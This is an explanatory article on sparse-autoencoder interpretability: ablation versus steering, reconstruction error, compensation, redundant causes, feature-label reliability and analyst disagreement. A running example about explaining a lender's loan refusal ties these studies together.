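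The score is 1.4 above the limit, so a feature is decisive only if removing it lowers the score by at least 1.4. "Short employment", which contributes 0.3, would be decisive for an applicant with a score of 3.2, but none of the three labelled features would be decisive for an applicant with a score of 6.0. Whether a feature is decisive therefore depends partly on how close the score is to the limit, and an applicant refused by a wide margin may have no decisive feature.

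Real models can behave like this too. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied an image model that distinguishes 70 families of aircraft. He chose eight features that matched recognisable things, such as landing gear, and tested each on the 50 image patches that activated it most. Removing a feature from the whole image lowered the score of the correct aircraft by 0.098 on average and never changed the prediction. Blurring the area around the patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, compared with 4.5% for a random area. The features did identify parts of the image that mattered, but the model seems to have spread the evidence over many features. (This is one small study of one model, with features picked by hand.)

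*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model that had to choose between names. The correct name led by 3.77 on average, and removing one feature for that name reduced the lead by about 0.7.

### What removing and adding a feature can test

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, distinguishes what the two main interventions, ablation and steering, suggest about a feature. If ablating a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the conditions tested. If steering with it produces the behaviour, the feature can be sufficient in that context, but steering may have bypassed the computation that normally activates it. Ablation therefore comes closer to telling an applicant what they want to know, because steering, as in OpenAI's experiments, shows only what a feature can do when someone strengthens it.

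Ablation has to leave the reconstruction error in place. Lamsiyah and colleagues write the correct edit as

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D contains the feature directions, z the original strengths and z′ the edited ones. A careless auditor might instead feed the edited reconstruction into the model, which also deletes the error. In the loan example, this would remove 0.9 along with the 1.2 from "postcode area". The score would fall to 2.3, and the postcode would wrongly appear decisive.

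The auditor also has to choose what to put in the feature's place. Common choices are zero, the average strength and the strength on another input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat these as different doses of the same intervention. If a feature has strength a on the original input and a′ on a partner input that differs only in the fact at issue, replacing it with the value v is a dose of

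λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is +1 when nothing changes and −1 when the feature takes its value from the partner input. Suppose "missed payment" has strength 4.0 on the real application, 1.0 on the same application with the missed payment deleted, and 1.6 on average. With the effect of 0.5 per unit from the loan example, the choices give different answers:

| Replacement value | Dose λ | Score | Decision |
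| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 (unchanged) | +1 | 4.4 | Refuse |
| 1.6 (average applicant) | −0.6 | 3.2 | Refuse |
| 1.0 (no missed payment) | −1 | 2.9 | Approve |
| 0 | −1.67 | 2.4 | Approve |

An auditor who used the average would conclude that the missed payment was not decisive. The value from the edited application fits the applicant's question best, because it is what the model would have computed without the missed payment.

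### Activations that no real input produces

An edited activation may be unlike anything the model computes by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. If an edit takes the first coordinate from one natural activation and the second from another, the result can fall outside the disc, as far as r√2 from the centre. In real models, they found that three common methods, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones. They also point out that some experiments in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* multiplied feature strengths by up to 15.

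A departure from normal activations is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if it switches on a part of the network that normal inputs never use, because the expected output then appears for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first tracks missed payments but has no effect on the score, while the second raises the score but is zero for every applicant. If an applicant with a missed payment has the activation (2, 0), removing the component along (0.71, 0.71) gives (1, −1), and the score falls because the second coordinate is now negative. Someone reading the test result could wrongly conclude that the model used the missed payment.

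Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often such mistakes can happen by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so normal behaviour didn't change. By switching them off, Liu and Chen could tell which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. Distrusting edits that land far from natural activations can fail as a safeguard. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the two simplest distance measures did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, because those successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

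A better check restricts every later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed neurons outside their usual range. On the three larger models, it scored only 0.39–0.70 when each neuron stayed within its range but the combination was unusual.

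The risk was greatest when an algorithm had searched for a direction that produced the desired answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of such successes relied on the planted pathways when these were visible in single neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes showed signs of a similar problem, but the figure was about 30% for a restricted search on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. None of these interventions removed an SAE feature. Removing one is probably safer than searching for a direction, because an SAE is unlikely to learn a direction that includes a coordinate that is always zero in its training data.

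### Later layers that compensate

Removing a feature can also understate its role, because later parts of the model may compensate for the loss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the best-known example. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the recipient. Three attention heads (components of the model's attention layers) contribute much of this prediction. Removing all three reduces the correct name's lead, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

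Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a completely dormant backup component can match an irrelevant one in its activity, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone. Their method therefore measures the effect of removing each component with the main components present and again with them absent, then ranks components by how much the effect increases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.941 at finding the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

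Ahmad and colleagues dispute that compensation has to involve a part that switches on. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they changed the signal in the one or two neurons that did most to separate true statements from false ones. Then they measured how the contributions of later neurons and other directions to the model's verdict responded. For a later direction r, the contribution nearly followed a straight line:

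E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part that doesn't depend on the changed signal, and γ_r is the strength of the connection. Of the 81 later directions that could be tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these had a negative slope. Directions with a negative slope already oppose the signal in the normal run, and removing the signal also removes that opposition. The directions were chosen for their links to words for truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for whole models.

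The dispute affects what a lender can tell an applicant. Suppose "missed payment" directly adds 2.0 to the score, but when an auditor removes the feature, the score falls by only 1.2, from 4.4 to 3.2. If a counterweight was already subtracting 0.8 in the original run, the feature's net contribution was 1.2. If a dormant backup added 0.8 only after the removal, the feature contributed the full 2.0 in the original run. In both cases, the model still refuses the loan without the feature.

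A gradient can help tell these cases apart because it includes a counterweight that responds linearly but misses a dormant backup. An estimate close to 1.2 would suggest a counterweight, and one close to 2.0 a dormant backup. The auditor could also remove the feature while holding the later components at their original values. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads fixed in this way, the correct name's lead fell sharply.

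### Two causes that are each sufficient

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) discusses a standard problem for this test, in which Jane and Julie both poison Bob. If each dose alone was enough to kill him, he would have died even if only one of them had poisoned him, so under this test neither caused his death.

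Removing features one at a time has the same flaw. Suppose a new applicant has a score of 5.5, of which "missed payment" and "unpaid court judgment" contribute 2.0 each. Removing just one of them lowers the score to 3.5, and the refusal stands. The refusal is reversed only when both are removed and the score falls to 1.5, so the two features together account for it although neither is decisive alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that such redundancy is very common in neural networks, so methods that rely on ablation probably miss many causes.

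The remedy is to remove features in groups, but ten features already form 45 pairs and 1,023 groups of any size. Adding up the effects of single features would avoid testing every group, but it can predict a group's effect poorly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tested this by steering a model with several features at once on exam questions. Adding up single effects left a large error of 0.64, and including the interactions between pairs only reduced it to 0.39. In a separate comparison of six SAEs for a small Gemma model, reconstruction error was almost no help in predicting which prompts would make the sum get the direction of a joint effect wrong.

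SHAP computes each input's share from many combinations of inputs, so it seems well suited to redundant causes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for SAE features with the measured effects of interventions. Most of the associations were not significant after correction for the number of tests. In one part of the study, SHAP values averaged over many inputs tracked the size of features' effects better than values computed for the input in question (0.37 against 0.08), though the single-input values better predicted the direction of the effect. These results come from one model, one SAE, one layer and one task, but they are a reason to measure joint effects directly. According to the paper, an ablation with no effect should not be treated as evidence that no feature carries the effect.

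### What past decisions can't reveal

Researchers often identify candidate features whose activity tracks an output over many inputs. Guo and colleagues prove that such data generally can't determine what an intervention would do. Suppose every past applicant with a missed payment also paid a late fee, and the two features were always equally active. If the model's score rises by 1 for each unit of "late fee" and ignores "missed payment", regressing the score on "missed payment" still gives a slope of 1, even though removing "missed payment" wouldn't change the score. A second model that used "missed payment" and ignored "late fee" would have given every past applicant the same score as the first, so no analysis of past scores and activations can distinguish the two models.

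Guo and colleagues split the gap between a statistical prediction and the first-order effect of an intervention into three parts:

- The model's response may be curved, so a slope fitted across inputs differs from the slope at each one.
- Other things may vary along with the feature, as the late fee does.
- The model may be more sensitive on the inputs where the edit is larger, which matters for ablation because it removes more from an input on which the feature is strong.

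In four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), when a statistical method selected a feature for a task, the feature's gradient-based effect was typically only 3–5% as large as its statistical slope. In three of the pairs, for about a third of the selected features, the statistical fit predicted practically no effect from removal, but the gradient predicted one. The fit used only the last token, and almost all of these features were never active there. An auditor who looked only at the last token of an application could miss features for the same reason.

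Gradients solve this problem because they come from the model itself, but they are accurate only for moderate changes. Guo and colleagues' predictions matched the measured effects almost exactly for small steps. For steps as large as the feature's highest observed strength, the predictions still had the right direction for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the measured effect differed from most predictions by more than half. Removing a feature keeps it within its normal range, so the gradient is more reliable for removal than for strong steering. It can still fail on a plateau, so a lender that has narrowed the list to a few features should remove them and measure the result.

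### Features that match a concept but are never active

A feature can have exactly the right direction and still play no part in the decision. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a very small model that compressed 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on the model's activations, a good one with 4 active features and a deliberately poor one with 13. For each of the 22 well-represented features, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction, then tested whether it was active when the known feature was present.

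In the good SAE, 2 of the 22 matches (9%) were never active, although their cosine similarity was above 0.9999. In the poor SAE, 17 (77%) were never active. The paper's summary describes the 77% as features that had passed the usual similarity test of 0.90, but the detailed results count all 22 best matches and mention only one of the 17 as having passed, at 0.92. A later run with stricter controls on the computation gives a fairer figure for the poor SAE: 18 matches passed the test, and 3 of them were never active. In the good SAE, 2 out of 22 were again never active.

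The small model stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the two inactive matches in the good SAE came from two such pairs. Suppose a model represents "clean payment record" and "missed payment" as opposite ends of one line. An SAE can cover the line with a single feature, but feature strengths can't be negative, so the feature is active for only one end. If that end is "clean payment record", the feature is inactive for an applicant who missed a payment, even though its direction is exactly the reverse of "missed payment". Removing it then has no effect, but steering with the sign reversed works, and in Bal's tests such features were among the most precise for steering.

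Bal arranges the tests for a feature as a ladder:

| Test | What passing it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature's direction matches the concept's | The dictionary contains the direction | Whether the feature is ever active for the concept |
| The feature is active when the concept is present | The encoder selects the feature | Whether other things activate it too |
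| Removing it affects the concept far more than anything else | Monitoring the feature can detect the concept | Whether steering with it works |
| Steering with the right sign affects the concept far more than anything else | The direction can control the concept | Whether the feature is active for the concept |

He also tried these tests on a public SAE for GPT-2 with 83 concepts, such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only 7 concepts matched a feature, even with the similarity threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those features was never active. Removing a matched feature typically affected the words for its concept only 1.6 times as much as the words for other concepts, compared with 134 times in the good SAE for the small model. Seven features are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but the results suggest that a clean match in a toy model is a poor guide to real models.

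All four tests measure what a feature does over many inputs. The "postcode area" feature could pass every one and still have had no influence on a particular refusal, so the lender also needs to check whether removing it changes the decision on that applicant's file. Bal recommends repeating the tests whenever someone retrains the SAE.

### The part of the decision with no label

In the loan example, the reconstruction error contributes 0.9. The lender can test whether the decision depended on this error by running the model on the reconstruction alone. The score is then 3.5, so the features in the dictionary were together enough for a refusal. Another applicant with the same error might score 3.6. Without the error, that score would be 2.7 and the model would approve the loan. The lender could still truthfully name features that contributed to this refusal, but it couldn't claim that they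 explain it, because the refusal also depended on the error, which has no label.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a simple linear formula can predict a large part of an SAE's error from the activation. The errors of smaller SAEs also predict how large a bigger SAE's error will be on a given token. So if an SAE has a large error on an unusual application, a bigger one may too.

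Although the error has no label, an auditor can look for its source by changing one entry in the application at a time and recording how the error's contribution changes. Suppose a different postcode removes the "postcode area" feature, which contributed 1.2, and also reduces the error's contribution from 0.9 to 0.1. The postcode's total influence would then be 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0. Changing the postcode would lower the score to 2.4 and change the decision, whereas removing the "postcode area" feature alone would not change it.

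### A guarantee about average loss

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, take a different approach to the missing part. They ask whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's behaviour to support a mathematical guarantee about the model. Their guarantee concerns the average loss, which measures in bits per token how badly a model predicts text. They replace the activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions, which gives a proxy model, and prove that

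R(M) ≤ R(P) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the average loss of the original model on new text from the same source. The other quantities are:

- R(P), the proxy risk, is the average loss of a proxy that can use only the features seen in an earlier sample of text.
- ε, the reconstruction loss gap, is the average difference in loss between the original model and a proxy that can use every feature.
- η, the support mismatch, is how often new text needs a feature that the earlier sample didn't contain. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss, about 17 bits for Llama-3-8B.

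For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the measured proxy risk is 6.21, the gap is 0.92 and the mismatch is 0.0029. Together they give a bound of about 7.17 bits. Adding a margin for having tested only 10,000 text samples raises the bound to 7.92.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a bound informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing every token at random. They also calculate a stricter version that allows for every possible set of features of the same size. All three models passed even this version:

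| Model | Samples needed | Original model's measured loss | Basic bound | Stricter bound | Random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

Beating random guessing is a low standard for a language model. The choice of layer also matters greatly in Llama-3-8B. At layers 4 to 16, the stricter bound would stay worse than random guessing no matter how much text the researchers used, because the reconstructions damage the model's predictions too much. In GPT-2 Small, the basic bound hardly changed between layers.

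Errors on individual inputs can be much larger than the average loss. With an average gap of 0.92 bits per token, up to 46% of the text samples could have a gap of 2 bits or more, which is a fourfold change in the probability of a typical token. Even at layer 30, the best layer tested, the proxy's most likely next token matched the original model's only 67% of the time. With a mismatch of this kind, a lender could explain a refusal by citing a set of features that would have led the model to approve the loan.

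Two of the paper's examples show how much the proxy's performance can depend on the prompt. At layer 24, which also passed the stricter test once the sample was large enough, the proxy correctly completed a logic puzzle about violinists with "silent". But on a similar puzzle about enzymes, it predicted "a" where the original model began the word "insoluble".

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's guarantee covers only average predictive behaviour, not the meaning or causal role of individual features. A lender could use it to reject an unsuitable layer before explaining any decisions. For a particular refusal, running the model on the reconstruction of the applicant's own file is quicker and more informative. In the loan example, the result of 3.5 shows that the reconstruction preserves this refusal, which an average over other files can't show.

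## Do feature labels say what the features respond to?

Removing a feature changes the score by the same amount whatever its label, but the applicant reads only the label. Suppose the feature that adds 1.2 to the score is labelled "postcode area" but responds to strings of letters and digits, such as customer numbers. The lender's calculation would be correct, but the letter to the applicant would give "postcode area" as the reason, and the applicant would contest something that played no part in the refusal.

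### How features get their labels

A dictionary can have millions of features, so developers usually have a language model write the labels. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Choose about 40 short passages from these places and mark the words on which the feature is active, with the strength of each activation.
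3. Show the passages to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.

A language model then scores the label by using it to predict the feature's activity. In detection scoring, the model is given the label and several passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method that requires more computation, the model predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

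The best-known figures, from 2024, are now dated. Labels that Llama 3.1 70B wrote for features of Gemma 2 9B had a median accuracy of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, compared with 0.51 for random labels. A quarter of the Llama labels scored below 0.63 on detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, down from about $200,000 with earlier methods. Newer pipelines work similarly. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small Gemini model writes a label of up to 20 words from 10 documents and tests it on 50.

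A label's score is hard to interpret by itself. Across 600 features, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) points out that such scores reflect both how good the label is and how interpretable the feature is, so a low score could mean a bad label or a feature that no short label fits. *DECODE* (2026) adds that the scores also depend on how well the SAE split up the activations. A high score doesn't show that the SAE learned anything, since partly random SAEs score almost as well.

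### Weak activations and similar passages

The choice of passages in step 2 affects the label. One Gemma feature is most active on the word "buffer", and from its strongest activations the language model produced a label about things that separate or protect. But the feature is also active on "buff" and on the television character Buffy. A label based on a random sample of activations included these and scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the label based on the strongest activations. Random sampling can also produce a worse label. For a feature about food and leftovers, it led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54, while the label from the strongest activations scored 0.89.

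Labels are less accurate for weak activations, even when the sample covers all strengths. Suppose the feature labelled "postcode area" is active in 1,000 past applications, strongly in 100 and weakly in 900, and the label is right for 98 of the strong activations and 540 of the weak ones. Testing the label only on the strong activations would give an accuracy of 98%. If the disputed application's activation strength of 1.5 counts as weak, the relevant accuracy is 60%.

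The choice of inactive passages also affects the scores, because random ones make the test easier. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) had one language model write feature labels and another use them to tell passages that activated the feature from inactive ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For randomly chosen features in eight models, the average scores were 0.72–0.83. They fell to 0.64–0.71 when the inactive passages activated another feature with a similar direction.

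Delisle and Tan also tested the 100 features in each model whose removal harmed its predictions most. In five of the eight models, these features scored only 0.47–0.57 even with random inactive passages, so their labels were nearly useless. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were 0.59–0.67. In these five models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance in the activations, and the SAE reconstructs it from dozens of features that differ from one training run to the next. Training the SAE without that direction raised the scores to 0.72–0.76.

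A lender also chooses its reasons by their effect, though on a single score. It should therefore check the labels of the features in its letters rather than rely on an average for the whole dictionary.

### What activates a feature and what it does

The procedure above produces input-side labels, which describe the text that activates a feature. An output-side label describes what the feature makes the model more likely to write. The two labels can fail to match because they depend on different parts of the SAE. The encoder's template determines when the feature is active, while the feature's direction determines how it affects the output.

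Among the features behind the classifier that confused profession with gender, EleutherAI found one that was active on punctuation and common words such as prepositions. The language model writing the label did not identify a pattern in them, but the feature's direction raised the scores of "she", "her" and "herself". An auditor who searched the input-side labels for gender would have missed this feature.

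Labels that describe how a feature affects a model's output need a different score from labels that describe what activates it. Paulo and colleagues had a model write text with and without strengthening a feature, then measured how much more probability a second model assigned to the label when given the altered text. This score separated SAE features from random directions. It was also high for many features that had scored poorly on tests of what activates them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labeling methods based on what activates a feature with methods based on its effect on output, and reports that combining them gives the most faithful labels.

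A refused applicant mainly needs the input-side label, because it points to an entry in the file. An output-side label might just be "refusal", which the applicant already knows. But the input-side label can mislead. Suppose a feature labelled "postcode area" is active on postcodes with many business parks and makes the model treat the application as a business loan, which has stricter rules. The applicant would probably assume that the lender distrusts the neighbourhood and defend it, instead of pointing out that the loan is for a car.

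### One label for many features

A label can describe a feature correctly without distinguishing it from other features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. According to the labellers' notes, some of these were active mainly in algebra, some in scientific writing and some in several languages.

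McCann also measured how much a label narrows the choice of feature. Identifying one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or 9.5 bits of information. A label provides 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing between about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" is shared by 101 features, so saying that a model used "a plural nouns feature" doesn't identify which one it used, and evidence about one of them may not apply to the others.

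The 82.1% is probably too high for an ordinary dictionary. Marks and colleagues had labelled many of these features while studying how models match verbs to their subjects, so plural nouns were bound to be common. More than half of the repeated labels also span several layers, whereas a lender might use only one layer. McCann expects machine-written labels to repeat even more often but hasn't measured this. Exact repeats may be rarer, because the hand-written labels averaged three words and machine-written ones are often longer. However, two differently worded labels can mean the same thing.

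A lender's letter can be seriously distorted when two features share a label. Suppose two features are both labelled "postcode area", and one adds 1.2 to the score while the other subtracts 1.0. The lender would report the first because it exceeds the threshold of 1.0, although together they add only 0.2.

Detection scores don't reveal collisions, because the label "plural nouns" can score well for all 101 features. McCann proposes testing each feature's label against similar features. The judge sees one passage that activates only the labeled feature and one that activates only a similar feature, then chooses the passage that fits the label better. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses the labeled feature's passage, so a label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs for each, the test takes about 32 times as much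 compute as a detection score.

### Statistical tests for features

Features can pass a test by luck when a researcher tests many of them, or checks the results as they come in and stops as soon as they look significant. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* addresses both problems with a method that works like a series of bets. For each feature, the researcher starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and uses ablations to bet against the hypothesis that the model doesn't need the feature. If that hypothesis is true, the stake can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This limit holds no matter when the researcher stops.

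When a researcher tests many features, each one needs stronger evidence. With 89 candidates and a limit of 5% on the expected share of false discoveries, a researcher can accept six features only if each one's stake has reached about 297, which is 89 / (6 × 0.05). Khera found six among 89 candidates in GPT-2 small, on the task of predicting who received the drink from John. An earlier approach, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applied to SAEs, compares features with artificial copies and found none on the same data.

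Passing the test shows that the model needs the feature for the task, but the feature's label could still be wrong. Five of Khera's six features had published labels that clearly fitted the task.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides similar guarantees for estimates of an effect's size. These guarantees still hold when the researcher concentrates on cases that seem likely to fail, as a suspicious auditor would.

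### Searching for counterexamples

Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. In their ranking, selected passages that activate the feature are weak evidence for the label, and correct predictions on new passages are moderate evidence. The strongest evidence comes from counterexamples and from distinguishing the feature from similar ones. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* found that labels tend to be too broad, and that sentences that don't activate the feature but resemble those that do are better at exposing this.

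Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, applied such tests to features that seemed to represent reasoning. They picked the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, then inserted a few of the words each feature responded to most into ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this made 45–90% of the features more active, including those where the effect was small. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23–66% of the features.

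For 248 of the remaining features, a language model guessed what each one responded to and wrote counterexamples. One counterexample, a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, began with "Okay" and used a style common in reasoning texts. The model also reworded real reasoning to stop the feature from activating. It found counterexamples for all 248 features. Because the search could run for up to ten rounds, this result shows that counterexamples exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

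Ma and colleagues suggest that sparsity itself favours single shared cues over content spread across many directions. Suppose reasoning texts share one cue with a strength of 3, while the reasoning is spread over 100 directions with a strength of 0.3 in each. Both have the same overall size, since √100 × 0.3 = 3. A sparsity penalty that lowers every strength by 0.5, stopping at zero, leaves 2.5 of the cue and none of the reasoning. The label "financial hardship" is therefore riskier than "postcode area", because people can express hardship in many ways.

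### Testing "postcode area" on one application

Every application contains a postcode, so the label "postcode area" doesn't predict when the feature will be active. The auditor has to make the label more specific, for example "the applicant lives in a harbour district". The auditor also has to decide how strong the feature must be to count as active. Ma and colleagues counted a false alarm only if the feature reached half its highest strength. If "postcode area" can reach 10, that rule would exclude everything below 5, including the 1.5 at issue. A limit of 1.25 is better because, at an effect of 0.8 per unit, the feature's contribution then reaches 1.0 and appears in the letter.

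The auditor then edits the applicant's file and reads the feature's strength, paying no attention to the decision:

| Edit | Strength if the label is right | What another result would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the postcode with one from an inland district | Below 1.25 | The feature responds to something else in the file |
| Name the harbour district in words instead of giving the postcode | At least 1.25 | It responds to the code, not the place |
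| Make the postcode inland and add a customer number that looks like the old one | Below 1.25 | It responds to similar strings |
| Change "renting" to "owns home" | At least 1.25 | It mixes the district with renting |
| Make the postcode inland and give the old one as the bank branch's address | Below 1.25 | It responds to the postcode wherever it appears |

When an edit moves the applicant inland, the auditor also has to change other clues to the district, such as a local employer's address.

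Five edits can expose a bad label but can't show how reliable a good one is. To test reliability, the auditor needs past applications similar to this one. The feature's strength should be between 1.25 and 1.75 in half of them, and below 1.25 in the other half, where another feature that is similar or has the same label should be active. A judge who knows only the label then predicts which group each application belongs to.

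The auditor can score these predictions as bets against the hypothesis that the label is right at most 80% of the time. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 after each correct prediction and by 0.2 after each wrong one. If the label is right exactly 80% of the time, the stake stays the same on average, because 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1. The stake passes 20 after 17 correct predictions in a row, or after 26 correct and one wrong.

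If the label fails, the lender can write a better one. *SAGE* (2025) automates this with language models that propose a label, write texts to test it, and revise or reject it based on the activations. The lender needs to test each new label on new applications, because it wrote the label to fit the old ones. A lender that tries five labels should also require a stake of 100 instead of 20, which takes 26 correct predictions in a row. If a label passes for strong activations but fails for those between 1.25 and 1.75, the lender can still use it in letters to applicants with strong activations, but not in this letter.

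## Would two auditors reach the same explanation?

The auditor who tested "postcode area" had to make several choices, such as how strong the feature must be to count as active. A second competent auditor, given the same model and application, might choose differently and leave the postcode out of the letter, in which case the reasons given to the applicant would depend on which auditor the lender hired.

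The most thorough measurement of this kind of disagreement concerns circuits, not SAE features. A circuit is a small set of a model's connections that, according to the researcher who found it, produces a particular behaviour.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two analysts with the same model and the same software would give a regulator the same account of how the model works. The account would form part of the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must draw up under the AI Act. Annex IV of the Act lists the contents of this documentation, and requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and an assessment of the measures people need to interpret the outputs. It doesn't mention circuits or features, but a provider could include interpretability results. For credit scoring, the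 documentation duty doesn't begin until December 2027.

The model was GPT-2 small, and the behaviour was the standard one of predicting who received the drink from John. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the formula that scores each connection (seven options)
- what replaces the signal of a removed connection (seven)
- the altered prompts that supply the replacement values (four)
- the metric for how well a circuit accounts for the behaviour (four)
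- the score a circuit has to reach, which determines its size (three)
- the wording of the prompts (two)
- the random sample of prompts (five)

Every option came from published software. Two of the replacement methods don't use altered prompts, so the options combine into 18,480 analyses. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the plan and the pass marks and drafted two abstracts, one for each outcome, so that neither could be written up as a surprise.

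One scoring formula crashed on the software's standard task, which removed 2,640 analyses. In another 8,279, no circuit reached the required score. Just over half of the remaining 7,561 used the same metric.

A published program then turned each circuit into a statement for the documentation. (Mahale avoided using a language model for this, because its own variation would have been impossible to separate from that of the circuits.) In the main version, the statement says whether the behaviour depends mostly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. The share of pairs of analyses that lead to different statements is

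F = 1 − Σ n_c (n_c − 1) / (N (N − 1))

where N is the number of analyses and n_c is the number that led to statement c. F was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses. The next most common, from 28.5%, was "late layers, sparse".

Mahale proposes a rule for when such a statement is fit to file. If π* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement, and α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate, the statement is "filable" only if

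π* ≥ 1 − α

The study set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, so 41.1% fails all of them. A much simpler statement for the person affected, which had only two possible versions, also failed, with a π* of 72.9%. The loosest tolerance isn't very demanding. If eight out of ten analyses give one statement and two give another, the first passes at 20%, although 16 of the 45 pairs of analyses (36%) disagree.

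Getting everyone to agree on one choice in advance helped less than one might hope:

| Choice that everyone makes the same way | Pairs that still disagree |
| --- | --- |
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Replacement method | 70.1% |
| Scoring formula | 70.2% |
| Required score | 70.7% |
| Altered prompts | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |

The choice of metric has the largest effect on the statements but explains only 0.7% of the variation in circuit size. The replacement method and the altered prompts together explain 78.8% of that variation. A standards body that looked only at differences between circuits would standardise the replacement method and leave most of the disagreement between the statements unresolved.

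#### Averages that misled

Circuit size made more difference than any of the seven choices, and it distorted three of the overall results:

| Result | All sizes together | Same size only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs that disagree, discovered circuits | 73.2% | 27.5% |
| Pairs that disagree, random circuits | 67.7% | 42.3% |
| How much more often statements disagree than the circuits' behaviour does | 33 points | Negative at 5 of 10 sizes |

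Discovered circuits looked more consistent than random circuits of the same size. Pooling all sizes reversed this result, because a random circuit with more than 1,000 connections touches every component of the model and so always leads to the same statement, which made the random circuits look consistent.

The 27.5% figure understates disagreement for much the same reason. The 2,692 largest discovered circuits, with 5,000 or 10,000 connections, all led to the same statement. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, which are closer to something a person could read, between 34% and 58% of pairs of equal-sized circuits disagreed.

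The analyses seem to have found different mechanisms, rather than describing the same one in different ways. Half of all pairs of circuits shared 4% of their connections or fewer, and the circuits also behaved differently. Two circuits gave the same verdict, right or wrong, on 60% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

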